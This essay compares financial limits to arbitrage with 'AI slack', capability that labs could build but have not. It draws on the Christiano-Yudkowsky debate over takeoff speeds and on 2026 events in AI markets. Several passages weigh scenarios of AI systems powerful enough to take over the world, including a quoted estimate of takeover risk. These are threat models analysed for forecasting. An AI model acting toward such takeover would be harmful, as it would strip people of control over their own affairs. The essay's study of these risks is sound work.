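# Limits to Arbitrage and Unexploited AI Slack

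## Arbitrage, mispricing and unused AI capability

Limits to arbitrage are the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting prices they know to be wrong. Financial economists developed the theory in the 1990s to explain why some mispricings lasted for months or even years even though professionals could see them. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence, where a company may know how to build a much better system and have the means to do so, yet not build it. How long such an opportunity can last, and what happens when somebody finally takes it, will affect how fast AI improves and how much warning people have. We start with finance because it has half a century of theory and data.

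### Prices, value and arbitrage

An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth given the income it will yield. A mispricing is a gap between that value and the price. Arbitrage means buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced. In the textbook version, a trader buys and sells the same thing at the same time in two markets and keeps the difference, which takes no capital and carries no risk. The buying raises the low price and the selling lowers the high one, so traders seeking profit move prices towards fundamental value.

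If enough traders look for mispriced assets, few should remain. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" available information. The economist John Cochrane, writing for Chicago Booth, stresses that this claim is narrow. An efficient market can still crash, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash from what people knew beforehand. He attributes efficiency to competition, fairly free entry and cheap information. When a signal suggests that an asset will be worth more, traders buy it until the price reflects the signal. He also calls efficiency an ideal that real markets only approach. Professional fund managers do not systematically beat passive funds, which fits the efficient-market hypothesis. But prices still move sharply when inside information comes out, so they had not already reflected it.

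CFA Institute's *Market Efficiency* (2025), a training text for investment analysts, similarly reports that most evidence supports the view that prices in developed markets reflect public information, and that the evidence does not support the stronger view that they also reflect private information. Only the view about public information has an obvious counterpart in AI, where the puzzle concerns improvements that outsiders could also foresee.

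### A sure profit that loses money

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) showed how far textbook arbitrage is from a real trade. Its example uses two futures contracts on German government bonds, or Bunds. A futures contract sets the price today for something to be delivered later, and the exchange collects losses and pays out gains as the price moves. Both contracts are for bonds with a face value of DM250,000 (German marks), delivered on the same date. One trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that the two contracts are identical.

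An arbitrageur buys a contract in London at DM240,000 and sells one in Frankfurt at DM245,000. If both contracts end at the same price X, she makes X − 240,000 in London and 245,000 − X in Frankfurt, for a total profit of DM5,000 whatever X is. But she does not get the DM5,000 at the start. She first has to deposit good-faith money with the exchanges, DM3,000 in London and DM3,500 in Frankfurt. If she is lucky, both prices then move straight to DM242,500, and each exchange pays her DM2,500 and returns her deposit.

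Suppose instead that the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 while the London price does not change. The Frankfurt exchange now charges her DM5,000, which it passes to the trader on the other side. Her reasoning was sound, and a newcomer entering at these prices would lock in DM10,000, twice what she stood to make. But she has now had to put up DM11,500 in total. If she can find the money, she still makes her original profit. If she began with only DM10,000, she has to close the position at a loss, even though holding it to the end would have guaranteed that profit.

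Real contracts differ in trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms, so even a simple arbitrage trade carries some risk in practice. Shleifer and Vishny consider whether a very large number of traders, each risking very little, could do the arbitrage without running short of capital. They reject this idea because such traders lack the necessary knowledge. A few specialists do most arbitrage, largely with other people's money, and those investors may withdraw it after a loss, just when the trade has become most attractive.

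### What keeps a price wrong

Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, a survey of the theory, sort the obstacles into four costs.

- Arbitrageurs bear risk, both that the two assets will pay out differently in the end and that other people's trading will push the price further off before then.
- To bet against an overpriced asset a trader must sell it short, that is, borrow it, sell it and buy it back later, and the borrowing fee can swallow the profit.
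- Lenders and exchanges demand collateral, known as margin, which caps the size of a position and can force a sale after a loss.
- Funds cannot always raise fresh equity from their investors, least of all after poor results.

Information also costs money to gather, so traders will not gather all of it. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia survey, therefore qualifies market efficiency by the cost of collecting information, a point that Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz developed into a paradox. In a bubble, informed traders can rationally buy the overpriced asset themselves if they expect its price to keep rising for a while, as Franzoni explains in *Limits of Arbitrage* (2026).

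A small model in Gromb and Vayanos's survey shows what risk does on its own. Outsiders suddenly want to buy u shares of an asset, and arbitrageurs supply them, hedging with a similar asset. The price settles at

p = d + ασ²(1 − ρ²)u

where d is the expected payoff, α measures how much arbitrageurs dislike risk, σ how uncertain the payoff is, and ρ how closely the hedge tracks the asset. With a perfect hedge (ρ = 1) the last term vanishes and the price is right. Now add a short-selling fee of c per share. Even with a perfect hedge the price stays at d + c, since nobody will bet against a gap smaller than the fee. Margin works differently again, because it makes the traders' wealth matter: they can close the gap completely if they are rich enough to post collateral on the whole of the outsiders' demand, and only partly if they are not.

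The sale of Palm, a maker of handheld computers, is the standard example of a prohibitive fee for borrowing shares. In March 2000 its parent 3Com sold a small stake to the public and promised 3Com shareholders 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share by the end of the year. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share had to be worth at least $145, but 3Com closed at $81.81. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $22 billion, and the anomaly lasted about two months. Anyone could see it, but Franzoni notes that there were hardly any Palm shares to borrow and that borrowing them cost about 30% a year.

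Palm was an extreme case of a fairly common mispricing. Franzoni summarises a study by Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford of 82 situations between 1985 and 2000 in which the market valued a parent company, excluding its stake in a subsidiary, at less than zero. The gaps took an average of 236 days to close, ranging from one day to 2,796. In about 30% of cases, an event such as a bankruptcy or a takeover prevented the gap from closing as traders had hoped. The main obstacle to arbitrage was that even after 16 years of data, arbitrageurs could not be confident that the strategy was profitable.

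The hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had bet heavily on AI companies, faced margin calls in July 2026 after those bets lost money (Fortune, 2026). An earlier Fortune (2026) report describes a loop in which banks wanted more collateral, the fund's founder Leopold Aschenbrenner sold stock to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. The investment firm Citadel eventually bought most of the fund's public portfolio at more than 10% below market value. Whether or not Aschenbrenner was right about what the shares were worth, he could no longer hold them long enough to find out.

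### Slack and overhang

AI slack is capability that nobody has built yet, although existing knowledge and obtainable resources would allow it. For example, suppose a company's best model answers 50 out of 100 questions on a legal reasoning test. A published paper shows that the same method should reach 60 with ten times the computing power, and cloud providers have the chips to rent, but nobody runs it at that scale. The ten additional correct answers are slack, and this slack is visible because anyone who reads the paper can work out the gain.

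Suppose two more such papers appear and nobody acts on them, so the gap grows to 30 questions. If a single company could close the gap in a few months, the slack has become an overhang, a large stock that someone could use up quickly. If closing the gap required a new power station and four years of construction, it would still be slack, but hardly an overhang.

Other writers use "overhang" more narrowly. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, it means that enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software, so many such systems can appear almost at once. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than older ones. In both cases, chips may sit idle because nobody has yet discovered the necessary algorithm. That is not slack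 in the sense used here, since nobody has passed up an opportunity they knew how to take.

The comparison with finance then runs as follows. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models.

| In finance | In AI development | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between price and fundamental value | Gap between the best model built and the best that could be built | A price is public; someone has to estimate what an unbuilt model could do |
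| Arbitrageur | Frontier lab | A trader buys an existing asset; a lab has to make a new one |
| Outside investor in a fund | Funder: venture investor, shareholder or parent company | A parent company may also direct the research |
| Convergence of prices | Release of a better model | Convergence pays everyone who holds the trade; a rival's release may pay a lab nothing |

### Mispriced shares and unbuilt models

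Shares in AI companies can be mispriced, but this is separate from slack, which concerns what people have built. *Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, a set of lecture notes from Iowa State University, distinguishes informational efficiency, which means that no information is wasted, from productive efficiency, which means that no physical resources are wasted. A wrong share price is a failure of informational efficiency.

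The Fundrise Innovation Fund, which listed in New York on 19 March 2026, is an unusually clear example of mispricing. The fund holds stakes in private technology companies, and in February the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI made up 21% and 10% of it (Fundrise, 2026). Within a week of listing, its shares touched $575, more than 31 times the $18.26 of assets behind each share (Ji, 2026, *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides*). Some premium may have been reasonable because valuations of private companies lag, but not one that large. The next day, the short seller Citron Research announced a bet against the fund, and the shares closed at $262 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Fund With Stakes in Anthropic, SpaceX Plunges After Short Report*). Many of the people best placed to sell could not, because Fundrise had locked up all shares bought before 20 February. When those shares could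 finally trade, on 14 August, the price dipped to $28.71, according to the newsletter CrowdfundedWealth (2026, *We said a supply wall was coming*). The price fell about 95% from its peak over those five months, but this is not evidence about what Anthropic or OpenAI could have built and had not.

Anthropic's own flotation in November 2026 is another example, because its share price fell within a few minutes while its models got no worse. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83. They then dropped to around $97, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026).

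Slack can also exist without mispricing. Suppose the imagined company from before would have to spend $10 million to raise its score from 50 to 60, and rivals would copy the result so fast that the company would earn back only $8 million. The company therefore doesn't make the improvement. Investors understand this and value the shares on the income from the existing model, so the share price is exactly right even though the ten questions remain slack.

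The two gaps can still affect each other. Fama opened his 1970 review by stating that capital markets exist to allocate ownership of the economy's capital stock, and CFA Institute warns that uninformative prices can misdirect funds. A lab with overpriced shares can raise money cheaply and build more than it otherwise would, while an underpriced one may have to postpone a training run it knows is worthwhile. Anthropic's flotation alone raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But proving that AI shares are overpriced would not show that the labs have run out of improvements to make.

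### From slack to jumps

Slack matters for forecasting because of what it can do to the pace of progress. A jump is a rise in capability much larger than the previous trend would produce in the same time. Write P for the capability that is possible at a given moment, A for the capability that somebody has actually built, and S = P − A for the slack. Over any period, then,

change in A = change in P − change in S.

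Suppose that what is possible on the legal test rises by ten questions a year. The best model actually built could follow any of these paths:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is possible | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Labs use slack as it appears | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Labs stay 20 questions behind | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Slack builds up, then one lab uses it all | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

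Labs that stay 20 questions behind leave slack unused every year, yet their models improve as steadily as those of labs that leave none. Persistent slack produces a jump only if it accumulates and then falls quickly. This requires an obstacle that holds back several labs at once until it is removed or a single actor stops believing in it. Accumulated slack can also fall slowly, if the improvements need years of construction or labs adopt them one at a time. Progress then runs above trend for a while without any single leap. A jump can also happen without a neglected opportunity, when a discovery suddenly raises P and a lab has idle hardware to exploit it immediately.

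Some limits to arbitrage keep a price gap steady, while others let it grow. A fixed short-selling fee holds an asset's price above its value by the amount of the fee for as long as outsiders keep buying, so the gap can last indefinitely without growing. Margin and equity limits can turn a modest gap into a large one, because losses reduce the capital of the arbitrageurs who would otherwise close it. The gap may then close quickly once new money arrives. Similarly, an obstacle to building better AI that works like a fee would keep models a steady distance behind what is possible, while one that works like a margin call could let unused capability build up until someone finds the money to exploit it.

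## The view that visible AI slack is taken early

If labs use slack as soon as it appears, none accumulates, and a jump can only come from a new discovery. The best-known case for expecting this is *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Its author, Paul Christiano, heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, and previously led alignment research at OpenAI. The essay is about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being useful to surpassing people at almost everything. It argues that a continuous acceleration spread over many companies is more likely than a breakthrough by a small group that leaves everyone else behind, which some futurists expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this gradualist position to the economist Robin Hanson, who defended it in 2008. In September 2021 Christiano defended the essay in a long written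 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff.

### Half the money, six months earlier

Suppose a company can raise $10 billion today to train a system powerful enough to take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise $5 billion for a weaker system that could transform the world but not take it over. Somebody would have built that system, because six months of profits before the stronger one arrived would have far exceeded its cost. By the same reasoning, the $5 billion system must have had a cheaper but still profitable predecessor, and so on back to products that companies already sell.

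He makes the same argument about military power. If a system would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have built a less expensive system earlier and gained a large advantage. The most powerful system is therefore built in a world that already contains others nearly as strong.

The essay therefore predicts that world output will double over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% that Christiano cited as normal in 2021. On this view, people would live through several years of very strange change before the most extreme year.

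This applies the efficient-market argument to training runs instead of bonds, and it needs similar conditions. A system built at half the cost has to be valuable, investors have to recognise that in time, and the builder has to be able to sell the product. Yudkowsky rejected the first condition. He compared AI to a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently when each neutron produces 1.001 successors than when it produces 0.999. If AI has a threshold like that, the half-cost system might earn very little, and AI would jump in capability without anyone having missed an earlier opportunity. Christiano called models of this kind "bonkers". He expected AI to improve smoothly at research, including AI research, as it had at other tasks.

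He expected individual projects to leap forward all the time, for instance when a team adopts a training trick it had been missing, but not the best systems in the field, because their builders have already taken the easy gains. As a rule of thumb, he would be surprised if research costing X dollars produced something worth far more than X, although ten times X would not surprise him in a case picked out for its success.

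### From innovation to industry

Christiano summed up his view in two claims, which he said usually hold, but not always. The first is that giant leaps are rare when many people are working on a problem and making steady progress. The second is that many people will usually be working on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money.

These claims rely on a contrast between an innovation and an industry. An innovation comes from a few people with little money, and it can improve on earlier attempts by a huge margin, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. Their aeroplane was also nearly useless at first, which is closely connected to why so few people were working on the problem. Aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and as they did, a growing industry took over the work of improving them. In an industry, such as computer chip manufacturing, many firms spend heavily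 and each improvement is small.

Christiano thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already well along this path. Early prototypes such as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had quickly changed researchers' expectations. By 2021 new ideas were increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size, so a lab without the idea could get a similar gain by spending more. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions. A newcomer would then have to outdo all the accumulated work.

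The atomic bomb is the awkward case for his view, and he placed it at the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI. He noted that it took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. But by his own figures, the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of munitions spending, so a well-funded field can spend only a small share of its money on the work that turns out to matter.

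A reader of the debate raised a related objection, that the prediction depends on how one defines a field. Very few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers started, but flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After any surprise, a defender of the theory could define the winner's field narrowly enough to call it uncrowded.

Christiano answered that such surprises account for a small share of technological progress by any measure. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field investors notice it well before it catches up. Observers can then track the smooth progress of both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. Another participant suggested a test from finance: looking at the returns on all startups, not just the famous ones. If startups as a group earned 100% while the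 rest of the economy earned 5%, investors would clearly be neglecting something, but if they earned 10%, the extra return would look like ordinary compensation for risk.

This makes the theory harder to rescue after the fact, but it also makes the theory statistical. Most important progress is supposed to be gradual, so AI could be an exception. Christiano also allowed that a private project might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. Outsiders would then see a leap where insiders had seen steady improvement.

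### The case of Go

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Yudkowsky treated the win as evidence that AI progress comes in jumps. Christiano attributed it to serious money finally going into a neglected problem. Before DeepMind arrived, individual programmers had written the leading Go programs, and one of these, Zen, was mostly the work of one person.

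His first estimate measured strength in stones, the head start that a weaker player needs for an even game. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 the best played like strong amateurs. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, which is close to the old trend. DeepMind kept improving it, and its 2017 successor was about eight stones stronger again. Christiano put that system seven to ten stones above trend and attributed about three of those stones to computing power. He granted DeepMind a lead of roughly five years.

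Yudkowsky suspected that stones made the leap look smaller than it was. The obvious alternative was Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Christiano redid the sum. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and the 2017 system stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress in 5 years, or 11 years ahead of schedule.

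He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware used during play. He also allowed for the tendency of programs that train against themselves to exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. That gave seven to nine years. On reflection he settled on about ten, and conceded that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

Even the larger figure fits his rule, because hardly anyone had been paying for better Go programs and progress sped up when somebody did. The same reasoning helped Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in a follow-up discussion, predict AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. He bet on AlphaGo partly because he knew how much more DeepMind was spending than anyone before it.

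Go also shows how much capability can remain unbuilt when nobody expects to earn much from it. Not all of the ten years was slack, since DeepMind had to discover some of its methods. The gain from computing power comes closest to being slack, because buying more machines required no discovery. The theory that people take valuable opportunities early barely applies to opportunities that look worthless, and a technique developed for one of those may be useful elsewhere.

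That worry came up again in November 2021 over EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from very little practice. By one estimate, its predecessor, DeepMind's MuZero, would have needed about four times as much practice to reach the same level. Yudkowsky suggested that this refuted Christiano's view. Christiano replied that DeepMind had not designed MuZero to learn from so little play, and that researchers had been working on the benchmark for only about two years. He guessed at improvements of roughly fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising. He said the result would have counted against his view if DeepMind had made a comparable effort in 2020 and failed, because he would then have given a new team only a 10–20% chance of a big advance.

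Yudkowsky answered that if neglect explains EfficientZero, it could also explain the system that begins the final takeoff. Christiano's defence has to rest on his second claim, that money attracts effort. That claim is the weaker of the two because it requires investors to recognise a valuable line of research before anyone has shown that it works.

### A normal rate of blunders

Shulman defended gradual progress without assuming that people seize every opportunity. Yudkowsky had complained that forecasts of an AI boom listed cheerful possibilities and left out the disasters that fill real history. Shulman replied that past economic growth and past AI progress both happened despite a normal rate of "insanity and screwups", including the failure to scale up neural networks as fast as money allowed. Extrapolations from that record therefore already account for such mistakes. He argued that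 AI's potential should get a "historically typical haircut", and that its effect would still be very large.

Suppose that people normally achieve a fraction k of what is possible, so that A = kP, where A is actual capability and P is possible capability. If k stays at 0.3 while P rises from 100 to 1,000, A rises from 30 to 300. Slack grows from 70 to 700, but actual capability still grows tenfold, as it would if there were no slack. Shulman can therefore accept that there is a lot of slack and still expect smooth progress. Only a sudden rise in k would produce a jump, for example if many companies corrected the same mistake at once.

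He also disputed that regulation would stop weaker AI systems from earning money. He reviewed the US economy industry by industry and found large areas where the law would permit rapid automation. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and robotic factories were already legal. Software was worth close to half a trillion, and almost nobody regulated how companies wrote it. If he was right, the half-price system in Christiano's argument would have many customers.

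Shulman cited AI Impacts' historical data on jumps, in which nuclear weapons were an extreme case. Progress in computer hardware was quite continuous, and software rarely made ten years of gains in one. A sharp break in AI performance on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. The break would have to come from a local discovery rather than larger inputs, and be much bigger than the effect of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

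### Where Christiano expects the rule to fail

Christiano did not treat a smooth takeoff as certain. In comments on the debate, he gave about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over a four-year period, and perhaps a 10–20% chance of the more extreme takeoff that Yudkowsky describes.

Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. The argument about half the money depends on somebody trying the intermediate sums. If funding skips those sums, nobody builds the intermediate systems, and the improvements they would have brought arrive together. Rapid growth in investment can therefore cause a jump, even though Christiano usually cites heavy investment as a reason not to expect one.

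He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing. Slack would build up because a rule or habit kept the systems out of research while they got better at it. Lifting the restriction would then release several years of improvement at once.

More generally, he found a fast takeoff caused by "various frictions" more plausible than one caused by a missing scientific insight. Most of the dispute then becomes an empirical question about how close AI development is to the best that people could do with what they have. Christiano had already got one instance of this question wrong. He believed that Nvidia was selling its AI chips at about ten times what they cost, and had predicted that Google, which already made its own, would compete harder for the market.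 By 2021 he thought he had been "just wrong" about that. The opportunity was easy to see, and Google was very well placed to take it. Yudkowsky replied more broadly that even financial markets, which have far more participants than AI research, react late to public news.

### His position in 2026

Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and now thinks very powerful AI may be close. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview with Patel (2026) published on 16 November, he spoke as a private citizen and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow. He means systems much better than people at almost everything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that two things changed his mind. OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about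 a month, and METR, an independent evaluator, had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, adds that Christiano expects AI itself to speed up development further.

None of this requires slack. In 2021 Christiano estimated that human researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI about once a year. He expected the doubling time to fall to about six months once AI did most of the work, and to keep shrinking after that. On that path, the limit of what is possible rises faster and faster, and labs use each improvement as it comes. His economic prediction from 2018 is harder to defend, because if superintelligence arrived within a year and world output doubled soon afterwards, there would be no time for the four-year doubling that he expected to come first.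 But he had allowed for something like this in 2021, when he said that AI companies would probably still make up only about 1% of the economy in a fast takeoff.

He also wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which Constantin reports could take six to twelve months. He thinks new methods spread easily between companies even without theft, which fits his older belief that no lab stays far ahead for long. But his proposed pause resembles one of his own exceptions. Labs would hold back improvements they already knew how to make while new chips kept arriving, and could then apply them all at once when the pause ended. The size of the resulting jump would depend on how many untried ideas the labs already have and how quickly they return to work.

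## The view that AI slack can last in plain sight

Christiano's argument depends on investors recognising a half-price system in time and paying for it. Yudkowsky doubts that they will, because he thinks people and institutions often leave large, visible opportunities alone. He also thinks weaker versions of a very powerful AI may earn too little to be an opportunity at all.

### Late news from Evergrande

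In September 2021 the Chinese property developer Evergrande was struggling to pay its debts, and markets fell sharply on the news. During his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he had read about Evergrande's troubles several weeks earlier. He argued that if far-sighted companies would invest early in AI, then far-sighted traders should also have sold early, and prices should have fallen gradually as the news spread. He thought markets had also been slow to react to Covid and to the American mortgage crisis.

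He then compared AI with stock markets, which have a great many participants and are easy to join. Carmaking and chipmaking have far fewer participants, and AI has fewer still. AI is also not an asset market, where anyone with an opinion can bet on it. If even stock markets fail to react early and smoothly, he saw no reason to expect wise investment to smooth the progress of AI.

Christiano replied the next day that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, less than the 2.5% it had drifted down over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky conceded that a 2% move is close to noise, and said he had meant the wider swings in assets closer to Evergrande.

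Even a wide swing does not prove that traders were asleep. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if a developer survives and $20 if it fails, and everybody knows there is a 10% chance of failure. The share should cost

0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $20 = $92.

Then a missed payment raises the chance of failure to 50% and lowers the right price to $60. The share has lost a third of its value over a danger that newspapers had covered for weeks, yet nobody made a mistake. Somebody who bet against the share at $92 would have made money this time, but would have lost money in most of the cases where the developer recovered.

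Yudkowsky had made much the same point in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), where he defended prediction markets against a journalist who mocked them for moving whenever a new poll came out. An efficient market also rules out the gentle slide he asked for in 2021, because traders who could see that a price would sink for the next three weeks would sell today. To show that markets reacted late, he would need to show that he could have repeatedly profited from the delay. He mentioned that he first bought an American share index on the day it hit its 2020 low, but one well-timed purchase could easily be luck.

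The same reasoning weakens the case for smooth progress, because prices can jump even in a market that is very hard to beat. Options are contracts that can insure an investor against a sudden fall, and Yudkowsky argued that Christiano should be willing to sell such insurance cheaply if he really believed in a smooth world. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the debate, objected that Christiano trusted markets more than Yudkowsky did and would charge the market price. Yudkowsky replied that in that case the future should behave like the market, where insurance against wild moves is not cheap. Christiano thought that markets jump much less often than option prices suggest, and offered to bet against sharp rises at better-than-market odds.

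One difference between prices and AI capability supports Christiano's view. A price can fall by a third in a minute because nobody has to build anything, but a lab needs months to train a model and years to build a data centre, so even a sudden change of mind would take time to affect capability.

The strongest part of Yudkowsky's argument concerns the number of organisations able to exploit an opportunity. Suppose each has a 10% chance of recognising it this year, independently of the others. At least one of a hundred organisations will almost certainly recognise it, but the chance falls to 27% if there are only three. A small field can therefore miss opportunities that a crowded one would find, although the prize in AI may be so large that the few able to compete for it search much harder. Christiano did not dispute that the world is full of silliness and waste, but he told Yudkowsky, "you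 have way more of that than I do".

### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

*Inadequate Equilibria* describes missed opportunities in more careful terms than the Evergrande exchange did. Yudkowsky calls a price efficient relative to a person if that person cannot predict its average change. By this standard, he considered the stock market efficient relative to himself and nearly everyone else.

Yudkowsky calls a market inexploitable when nobody can profit from its prices, even if they are inefficient. He imagines a town of 100,000 houses, with 10,000 for sale. Twenty thousand buyers believe that prices can only rise, while 10,000 hedge fund managers suspect that the local oil business will collapse. The managers cannot sell houses short, so the optimists bid against one another until half of them give up. The managers know the resulting prices are too high, but they can only avoid buying.

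Real houses are harder to judge than this example suggests. *Arbitrage in Housing Markets*, by the economists Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko, argues that comparing the cost of owning with the cost of renting gives only an imprecise idea of what a house should cost. Owned homes differ greatly from rented ones, owners differ from renters, and much of the cost of upkeep is invisible to researchers. Volatile prices also make short-term arbitrage risky. So the hedge fund managers might lack good grounds for confidence as well as a way to bet.

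Fees, like a ban on short sales, can let a mispricing last in plain sight because hardly anyone can profit from correcting it. During the 2016 American election, Hillary Clinton's implied chance of winning was 60% on the betting site PredictIt and 80% on its larger rival, Betfair. In principle, a gambler could pay 60 cents on PredictIt for a dollar if Clinton won and 20 cents on Betfair for a dollar if Donald Trump won, a return of 25% on a nearly certain dollar. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and capped each bet at $850. Yudkowsky, who also owed income tax and could not use Betfair, calculated that buying Clinton shares would earn him little more than $30.

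Adequacy means that people have already taken the obvious chances to turn one thing into another, such as money into healthy years of life. In Yudkowsky's model, researchers want citations and funders want prestige, so a cheap project that would save many lives but bring neither will not happen. If a single researcher decides to do it anyway, no funder will pay, and if a single funder decides to pay, no qualified researcher will apply. The neglect lasts because both groups have the wrong incentives. If the funders cared about saving lives, one determined researcher would be enough to get the project done.

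Slack can also last when only one institution is allowed to act. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan had kept money too tight for years, at enormous cost to the country. Investors who agreed with him could not create yen themselves. When the bank loosened its policy, asset prices rose sharply and immediately.

He warned that anyone can invent an argument of this kind about almost anything. He tested one of his own when ordinary light therapy did not cure his wife's winter depression. Although he had found no study of the idea, he hung about 130 bright bulbs around their home, and he reports that this mostly worked. The test had only one patient and no control group, but he had at least checked his suspicion that the idea had been neglected.

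### Which word fits AI slack

Efficiency describes prices, so it does not apply directly to unbuilt capability, which nobody trades. Slack is closer to inadequacy, because labs could turn money and chips into better models at a known rate and have not done so. If slack lasts while everyone can see it, it must also be inexploitable, because otherwise someone would have exploited it.

The housing example, however, is about overpricing, while slack is more like underpricing. A ban on short sales keeps prices too high, but Yudkowsky stresses that it does not keep them too low, since any investor can buy a bargain. Exploiting slack likewise means spending more on AI, which a ban on short sales does not prevent. Limits on short selling can explain why people overpay for AI companies, but not why a lab would leave a profitable improvement unbuilt.

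PredictIt's fees and the Bank of Japan are better analogies. As with PredictIt, an improvement may cost more to exploit than it returns, in which case the slack can last indefinitely even if everyone acts sensibly. Or, as with the Bank of Japan, the people who see the slack may be unable to act on it. A researcher without chips and a funder without technical knowledge could both want the same model, and neither could build it alone. But a frontier lab employs the researchers and controls the chips, so it can act by itself. There are also several such labs, whereas Japan has one central bank, so visible slack can last only if every lab is unwilling or unable to exploit it, or is wrong about it.

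These obstacles also end differently. If a fee falls a little each year, labs will take up the slack gradually, but if a few decision-makers are holding back for the same reason, the slack can build up until one of them reconsiders, as happened in Japan.

### Ninety-five per cent of the parts

Yudkowsky's other argument doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. He accused Christiano of assuming that a system with 95% of the technology must have at least 10% of the effect. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or which digital currency came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have hardly changed the planet.

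Steady improvement can produce a sudden change in value. For example, suppose an AI system does office jobs of 20 steps each, and one wrong step ruins the job.

| Steps done correctly | Jobs done correctly |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A customer who has to check every job unless at least 98% come out right may pay almost nothing for the first two systems. Yudkowsky thought of self-driving cars this way, since a car that can handle 99% of road situations is nearly worthless on ordinary roads.

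The company in the earlier example could seek $5 billion for a system half as expensive as the decisive one. Investors should fund the system if it would earn $20 billion before its successor arrived, but not if it would earn only $50 million. In the second case, investors can't profit from funding a weaker system early, so the first system worth building is already very powerful.

Whether this involves slack depends on the missing 5%. If nobody has discovered how to supply it, no slack exists before the discovery, and the limit of what is possible jumps when somebody makes it. If labs know how to supply it but the complete system costs too much, the unprofitable steps toward that system are slack, and somebody takes them all at once when they can afford to build it.

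Laws can also create a threshold. Yudkowsky said that his 99% cars would work in a new city with fences that kept everyone else off the roads, but nobody was building such cities. He thought that rules in modern economies block small improvements, so only inventions big enough to get around the rules succeed. He said an online currency 10% better than its predecessors would have been illegal, so its inventor had to create Bitcoin instead. Carl Shulman's survey of lightly regulated industries is the best answer to this version of the argument, since software companies can sell a modest improvement right away.

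Christiano responds to the technical version by arguing that engineers, unlike evolution, try to make each model useful. If that requires some general ability, he argues, they will look for a crude form of it early and accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. A commenter on the debate compared Yudkowsky's AI to a steam locomotive with a missing valve, which moves only as fast as people can push it until somebody fits the part. Another replied that real steam engines were at first so wasteful that they were good only for pumping, and that engineers needed several generations of improvements before an engine could haul its own weight.

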